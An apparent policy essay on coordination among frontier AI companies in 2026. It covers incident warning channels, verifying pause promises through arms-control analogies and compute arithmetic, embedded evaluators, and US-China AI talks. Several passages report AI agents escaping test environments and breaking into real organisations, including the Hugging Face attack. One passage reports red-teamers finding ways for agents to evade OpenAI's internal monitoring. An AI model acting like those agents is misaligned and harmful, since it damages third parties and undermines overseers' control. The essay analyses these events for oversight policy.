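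An emergency contact at a leading AI company would also have helped Hugging Face. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, an openly available Chinese model that they could run themselves (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A contact at Anthropic or OpenAI might have arranged an exception within the hour. OpenAI did add Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but only after the two companies had made contact (OpenAI, 2026).

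Other AI companies learned of the danger when the public did. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had not noticed the intrusions before the review, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI had told its rivals what it found on 5 July, Anthropic could have started looking 18 days earlier.

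Rivals who wanted to know more had to ask in public too. John Schulman of Thinking Machines asked OpenAI on X for a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). That answer was reasonable two days after the announcement, but a private channel would have let Schulman's company hear preliminary answers that OpenAI was not ready to publish.

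A channel probably could not have prevented the break-in altogether, because the people who would have sent the warning didn't understand what they were seeing. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of agents communicating with each other. Google could not have warned anyone about its own models' break-ins that May, because it learned of them only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

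A rule that didn't depend on anyone's judgment might have worked better. If the companies had agreed to report every case of an agent reaching the internet without permission, however harmless it looked, OpenAI would have sent a notice in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Someone at another company might then have asked why OpenAI was still running the tests.

### One contractor, four companies

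The incidents at Google and Anthropic, and some of those at OpenAI and Meta, happened in tests run by Irregular, a security contractor. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular told Sabin that it notified all the "relevant labs" in late July and has since fixed the problems on its side. The private warning therefore took a few days at most. Irregular could spread it quickly because it worked for all four companies and did not compete with any of them.

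The public waited much longer. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed the incidents separately, and Google went last. Google had thought it did not need to tell the public, and confirmed the incidents on 18 September, the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. If the heads of the four companies had met in August, they could have agreed on one announcement, so that none of them would have had to look worse than the others by speaking first.

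### Telling a government before the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each learned, from tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the mathematics behind internet encryption has weaknesses. According to the joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

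Going to the government first made sense because a rival AI company could not have fixed the problem. Banks, browser makers and public agencies have to replace the old encryption, and the government can press them to hurry. Neither company could have known alone that two groups had found such weaknesses independently within months. Officials who heard from both knew this, and could infer that a third group could probably find them too.

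The public announcements went less smoothly. On 30 November Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on newer forms of encryption. Two days later the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while officials said separately that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the price of bitcoin plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The joint statement came three days after the agency's warning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. The companies and officials should have agreed on the statement's wording before the first announcement.

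Reporting to one government first has another drawback. The National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. In this case it urged everyone to upgrade, but companies that always report this way are trusting the government to warn everyone each time.

Governments may also forget to tell the other developers. Once their own models became good enough to attack encryption, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would need safeguards like those Anthropic and OpenAI are adding. Google publicly backed the agency's call, so it must have known roughly what the danger was, but how much detail it had is not public.

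### Ways to make sharing safer

A **neutral clearing house** could receive reports from every company, remove the names and pass on what others need. American aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes their identities before publishing anything. For AI, a clearing house could also see several companies' test results and decide when a warning would do more good than harm. But the secrets it held would be very valuable, so it would need excellent security.

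**Anonymous reports** work better for pilots than they would for AI companies. There are many thousands of pilots, but if five companies belong to the clearing house, each recipient has only four possible senders to consider. If the report describes an ability that only two companies' models could have, the recipient may guess the sender immediately. Anonymity would therefore hardly hide who reported a breakthrough, though it would hide the source of an ordinary security mistake fairly well.

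If the companies agreed on categories of notice, their staff could send them without asking permission each time, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do. The forum's three categories are a good start, and the companies could add a fourth for escapes and break-ins by their own agents. They could also release detail in stages. The first notice would list what to check, and only engineers who had to repair something would get the technical description.

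Lawyers should approve those categories in advance and attend any meeting of the heads. They should not have to approve each emergency notice, because waiting for a lawyer could delay a warning until after an attack.

### What the heads need to hear

Staff can handle most of these exchanges, usually better than the heads can. An engineer can act on a report of a security flaw at once, while a chief executive could only forward it. The heads don't need to know how a rival's model works, and it is safer if they don't, because they decide what their own company builds next.

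The heads need to hear about a danger when the right response is expensive. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the break-in, along with the models derived from it. The head of any rival with a similar model should know why. The heads should also hear when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold, and when the same failure turns up at several companies, as it did with Irregular's tests.

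Before each meeting, each company's head would have to ask staff what had gone wrong since the last one. If OpenAI's head had asked in June, staff might have mentioned the agents that had reached the internet in May.

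## Whether promises can be checked

Engineers who receive a warning about a faulty testing environment can look for the fault themselves, but they can't check for themselves whether a rival has started a training run it promised not to start. Once company heads move from sharing warnings to agreeing on limits, each will want a way to tell whether the others are cheating. John Schulman, who signed the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

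### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

In the harsher of the earlier invented examples, two careful companies get 10 each, two racing companies get 4 each, and a company that races against a careful rival gets 12. Suppose the two heads have promised each other to be careful. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a cheat gets caught before the cheating pays off, after which both companies race. Cheating then brings 4 with probability *p* and 12 otherwise, which averages

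4*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 8*p*.

Keeping the promise brings 10, so it is the better choice when 10 > 12 − 8*p*, or when *p* is more than 1/4.

Inspectors could miss most violations and still make cheating not worth the risk. They also get more than one chance to catch each violation. If a secret training run lasts three months and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, their total chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is just enough to make the run not worth the risk.

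But the required *p* rises quickly with the payoff from racing alone. If a lone racer gets 40 instead of 12, *p* has to exceed 5/6. A company head who thinks one secret run could bring a permanent lead might value it even more highly, and then hardly any inspection would deter them.

False alarms also raise the minimum *p*. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest company 20% of the time, and each accusation starts a race, honesty is worth only 8.8 and *p* has to exceed 40%. The model also assumes that each head is sure the other is keeping the promise, and that a company either cheats completely or not at all. A real company might exceed a limit by 10% and dismiss the excess as negligible. The only punishment in the model is a return to the race, so adding a fine would lower the *p* required.

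### From satellites to inspectors

The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 on nuclear missiles and missile defences relied on spy satellites for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellite photographs could show missile silos, so the negotiators froze the number of land-based launchers, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The missile agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which photographs could not show, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads.

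The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each country inspect the other's missile facilities. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Before the treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev had allowed private American scientists to set up earthquake monitors near a Soviet nuclear test site.

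Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Once a team named a site, its hosts had nine hours to get the team there. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so the Americans measured what left the factory and X-rayed some of it.

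The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might have missed the missile even if inspections had continued, since they could visit only listed sites. Still, relying on a promise after its inspections end is risky.

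### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years over whether to believe them. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that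 it had existed.

Negotiators later spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger trade and defence secrets. Both problems are real in biology, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. AI has a similar problem, since the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. But a frontier training run needs far more equipment than a germ laboratory does, which gives inspectors something to look for.

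### What a credible pause would need

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute set out what it would take for companies to trust a pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote, gives five conditions:

1. **Participants.** Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, have to stop under the same conditions.
2. **Proof.** Each has to be able to verify that the others have really stopped.
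3. **Trigger.** The agreement has to specify what starts the pause.
4. **End.** It also has to specify what lifts the pause.
5. **Adjudicator.** Somebody has to decide whether these conditions have arisen.

Favaro and Clark think compliance will be harder to prove than it was for missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos, the equipment has many other uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. They cite the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but add that such systems took decades to build: "We don't have that long." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

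The institute did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would adjudicate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported that OpenAI would leave such decisions to democratic governments.

Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he wants a slower pace instead. Companies might accept a slower pace more easily, but it would be harder to check. Any large training run would violate a full pause, whereas checking a slower pace would require inspectors to agree on how to measure the speed of a company's AI development and then measure it.

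### Computing power and training runs

Large training runs are hard to hide from satellites because they need so many chips and so much power. A leading AI chip of 2024 could do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ calculations in that time would take about 290,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes.

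Nobody can hide a site like that. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest data centres from satellite photographs and building permits. But a frontier company doesn't need to hide its buildings, because everyone knows it runs chips for its customers. If it has a million chips and secretly diverts a tenth of them, it can finish the same run in about 290 days with no visible change in the photographs.

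Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Several layers help because a cheater has to get past all of them. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of catching a secret run, together they have a 27% chance, the same as in the earlier example. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

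One proposal would require companies to save encrypted records of a model at regular points during training and to describe what they did in between. An inspector would pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and check whether the results matched. Researchers have tried this only on small models.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a related check in *DiFR* (2025). They regenerated a server's answers using the same model and the same random numbers. They could almost always tell from about 300 tokens (word fragments) of output when the server had used a compressed version of the model. A company could use such a check to prove that its chips had been answering customers, but it would have to account for nearly all of the chips' working time.

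The way companies now train models makes promises harder to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computing goes into these attempts, which look a lot like ordinary answers to customers.

Limits on computing power also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that took eight times the permitted computing when the limit began would be possible within the limit two years later. The 1972 freeze on launchers had a similar weakness.

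Someone inside the company could check a training promise much more simply. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. An evaluator with access to the company's computing schedule could confirm that no run above an agreed size had started early. The evaluator could publish that finding in one sentence and reveal almost nothing about the model.

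### Internal use and release

A promise not to release a model needs no inspectors, because customers would notice the release. But it does not restrict the model's use inside the company, where the Hugging Face break-in began. A company that pauses releases can still use its best model to build a better one.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Outsiders can't see whether it keeps this promise. To check, an evaluator would need records of which models employees and agents had used, and for what.

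Competing companies have already given the same outside group some access of this kind. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. SpaceXAI did not take part.

Records are useful only if they cover the right activity. That autumn, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. An inspector relying on those records would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

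### What employee-like access has meant so far

In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the "key step" in making promises about pace verifiable. They would check that a company kept its commitments, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. The day after Altman matched the offer, Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "embedded evaluators" meant.

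Outside groups quickly suggested standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories, asked for evaluators who control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company. It also asked each company to admit several organisations with different expertise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

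Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a large business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it seems to fail the forum's test of independence.

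METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of inside access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If that threshold had been the trigger for a joint pause, Anthropic and METR might have disagreed about whether the pause had begun. The Anthropic Institute wants an adjudicator because such disputes are possible.

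Readers could not judge the dispute over automated research for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but during a joint pause those same developers would need convincing, and they would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

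OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation at OpenAI | Main task | Announced size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably another test of its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
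| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration |

The tasks and lengths come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

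Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

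By early December one of the evaluators, Apollo, was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Some of OpenAI's terms are better than critics suggest. The company can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can also tell the public what it could not examine and how that weakens its conclusions. Disclosing a refusal shows others where to be suspicious, as when a treaty inspector reports that guards turned the team away from one building.

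The larger gap is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly asked an evaluator to certify that it has slowed down. The four assignments at OpenAI concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to measuring pace, because it examines how much AI speeds up research there. A company head who wanted to trust a rival's promise to slow down would need evaluators to certify the slowdown at both companies, under the same terms and for as long as the promise lasted.

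### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced its programme, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

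The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

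Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company needs to stop employees from giving away its secrets, even to a friendly evaluator. But employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide it is safer not to answer an evaluator's questions, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI's later terms offer little reassurance. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The companies could agree on a common written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for about 15 years until one of its scientists talked, which he had to leave the country to do.

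## Whether talks work without China and other absent developers

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance take no part in the American talks, and the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see what those companies are training in China. Their absence matters less for sharing warnings than for agreeing to slow down. A warning about a faulty testing environment helps every company that receives it, but a slowdown gives the absent companies time to catch up.

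### How far ahead the Americans are

The size of the American lead depends heavily on how people measure it. It looks smallest on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 there and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 scored 1,464, according to 王智远 (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*. On the site's scale, a model that is 39 points ahead should win

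1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

of comparisons, which is only a little better than a coin toss. 王智远 concludes that the gap has almost closed. But people choosing between chat answers learn little about whether a model can spend a day breaking into a computer network, and newer models have since replaced both of these.

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR has found, models seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

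In September 2026 American models still held the first six places on the Arena leaderboard, though seven or eight of the top 20 were Chinese. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. Any estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is a guess, but several months, probably less than a year, is reasonable. The lead over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, is about the same, because the best of those are Chinese.

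Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that "lead" means little until someone specifies what the lead is in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. The lead that matters for a decision about slowing down is probably in abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking, and public measurements of those are much scarcer.

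### Why the lead limits a slowdown

Simple arithmetic can check Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies work at half their usual speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies gain half a month every month and catch up after 14 months. By then the American companies have made seven months' progress, so they are seven months behind their original schedule. If they stop completely, the Chinese companies catch up after seven months, and the delay is again seven months.

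In general, with a lead of *L* months and American companies working at a fraction *r* of normal speed, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. The total delay is

(1 − *r*) × *L*/(1 − *r*) = *L*.

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but buys no more time.

A seven-month lead would not give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes to have for studying how models go wrong. He therefore needs a longer lead or slower progress in China, and he asks for both. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he would protect the lead by refusing to sell China AI chips or the equipment for making them, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and tightening security at American companies. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent and mainly lack computing power, so chip controls might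 well lengthen the lead. The controls would also protect Anthropic's business, and Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern, not a threat to national security.

The arithmetic assumes that Chinese companies would keep the same speed whatever the Americans did. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, they would slow down too. In the example, if their speed fell to three quarters of normal, they would need 28 months to catch up, which would double the American delay to 14 months. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. If the agencies are right, a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than Amodei suggests, though nobody has measured how much less.

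A longer American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before it was too late. The break-ins of 2026 also make it hard to accept Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" risks that Chinese projects would run.

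### From a weapons ban to a speed limit

Amodei describes four levels of possible deals between governments. Each level would require a country to give up more and let outsiders see more than the one before.

| Agreement | What a country gives up | What the other side has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a few dangerous uses | Almost nothing it wants | Whether models refuse to help |
| Testing before release | Some speed and secrecy | Whether the tests are honest |
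| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Possibly a decisive advantage | What AI does inside companies |
| Limit on overall progress | The chance to overtake, or to get further ahead | Nearly all large-scale computing and research |

**A ban on dangerous uses** is easiest to agree on because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably agree on such a ban. A company that releases an open-weight model still cannot stop users from stripping out its safeguards, so to comply it would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep the model private.

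**Testing before release** is harder because a test that shows a model is safe also shows what it can do. The two governments would have to agree on the tests and trust each other's testers. But each side would lose only some time by testing, and both would like to avoid an accident with their own models.

**A speed limit on self-improving AI** would apply to work done entirely inside a company, and the two sides would first have to agree on what to measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That share doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's research was going, since much of the code may have been routine. A government that accepted the limit would also give up the one kind of progress that might put it permanently ahead.

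**A limit on overall progress** also raises a dispute over which country gets to lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This dispute was easier to settle in the missile treaties that Amodei cites as a model, because Washington and Moscow already had enough missiles to destroy each other. Beijing might accept a limit that let China catch up and then held both countries to the same pace, but Washington would see it as giving up the US lead.

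*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of Amodei's levels. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. Verification is central to the plan because the researchers assume the members won't trust each other. As a smaller first step, the Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

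### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to a new round of talks. Former US officials argued that the new talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can presumably learn about America in the same way, which may be why both governments keep agreeing to talk.

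A near-accident that spring showed the kind of problem such talks might address. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN revealed this on 18 September, citing four sources. 王智远 points out that officials from the two countries met in New York two days later and the incident channel soon followed, though neither government has linked the events. CNN's story can't have started the talks, since the leaders had agreed to them in May.

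On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" instead of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

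The United States and China announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents before they had settled how it would work. 王智远 writes that in late September the governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. On 12 November they were still developing the channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Nothing made public by early December shows that anyone had used it.

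Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

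Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for building a habit of talking before an emergency. The experience of the Cold War navies supports their argument. American calls to Beijing have gone unanswered in past crises, so the new channel needs officials who are given permission in advance to answer.

### Scientists and Chinese companies

Unofficial talks have produced more specific statements than the governments have. The **International Dialogues on AI Safety** have brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023, when they first met at Ditchley Park in England. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.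 This is close to the third level that Amodei proposed two and a half years later. But the participants don't control any frontier training runs, so like the scientists at Pugwash, they can persuade a government but can't make commitments on its behalf.

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, promising not to build a model whose risks it cannot control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, committed through a Chinese industry alliance to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Like the American pledges, these are voluntary, and outsiders have little way of knowing how well the companies keep them.

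### Getting the heads into one room

None of these channels is publicly known to bring together the heads of American and Chinese frontier AI companies. Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi in Washington in September, but that would not count as a safety meeting.

Talks with Chinese companies face higher legal barriers than talks among American ones. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist, so an American company may need a licence to give it unpublished technical information. The rules probably don't cover a bare warning that agents have escaped, but they might cover a description of the flaw. An antitrust exemption would not change these export rules. The Senate bill treats China mainly as a source of theft and attacks, so lawyers might hesitate to rely on it for a call to Beijing.

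Heads of Chinese companies would also need their government's approval, at least informally. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If American and Chinese chief executives met, the Americans could be accused of helping an enemy and the Chinese of leaking secrets.

Amodei's language may make the invitation harder for China to accept. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), one reader's letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after he had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. But governments do negotiate with people who insult them. Conflicting interests are probably a bigger obstacle, since in November Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

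The first contact should therefore probably be through the two governments or at a meeting of safety staff in a third country. The Center for American Progress argues that mutual self-interest is enough, even without trust. Both sides would like to know quickly if agents like those in the Hugging Face attack were loose on the internet.

### Absent companies nearer home

Some of the missing participants are American. SpaceXAI and Meta have each stayed out of some of the industry's joint arrangements. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke against a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing developers, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal of money. Huang's dissent matters much less to an emergency line, which Nvidia has no obvious reason to oppose.

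A small group can also do harm by shutting others out. If five companies write the safety tests and tell only each other about security flaws, a start-up will have less safe models and more trouble selling them. A fair rule would admit any company whose models reach a published level on an outside test, without a vote by existing members. Companies below that level, such as Hugging Face, could still receive warnings about security flaws.

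Wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. If each company that learns the details of an unrepaired flaw has an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 8% with four companies and about 55% with 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). This is another reason to release details in stages.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that widening the membership to more companies or democracies would not be enough. It calls for a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards. Those countries have a good claim to a say over limits on AI, but a process of that size would be too slow for an emergency call.

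### What incomplete talks can do

People who call partial talks useless are usually thinking of a slowdown, and they are partly right about that. Anthropic says that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A slowdown by all the leading American companies would do more, because they could slow down for as long as their lead over China lasted without being overtaken. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that pacing within one country is valuable despite the threat from China, and that it should become international as early as possible. A seven-month lead could allow enough time to fix a known fault in one model, but a slowdown of a year or two would need China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

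Warnings depend less on full membership. If ten companies worldwide could each cause or suffer from an incident, and five of them have joined an emergency line, the line covers 20 of the 90 ways one company could warn another, or 22%. That is a low share given that half the companies have joined, but each of those 20 warnings is useful by itself. If a sixth company joins, the line covers 30.

The earlier precedents fit this distinction. Joliot-Curie's refusal to take part ruined a 1939 plan to keep nuclear research secret, because one published paper was enough to reveal it. The American and Soviet navies made their own encounters safer even though no other navy had signed their agreement. Irregular's warning about its faulty tests would have been no more useful to the AI companies it worked for if Chinese companies had also received it.

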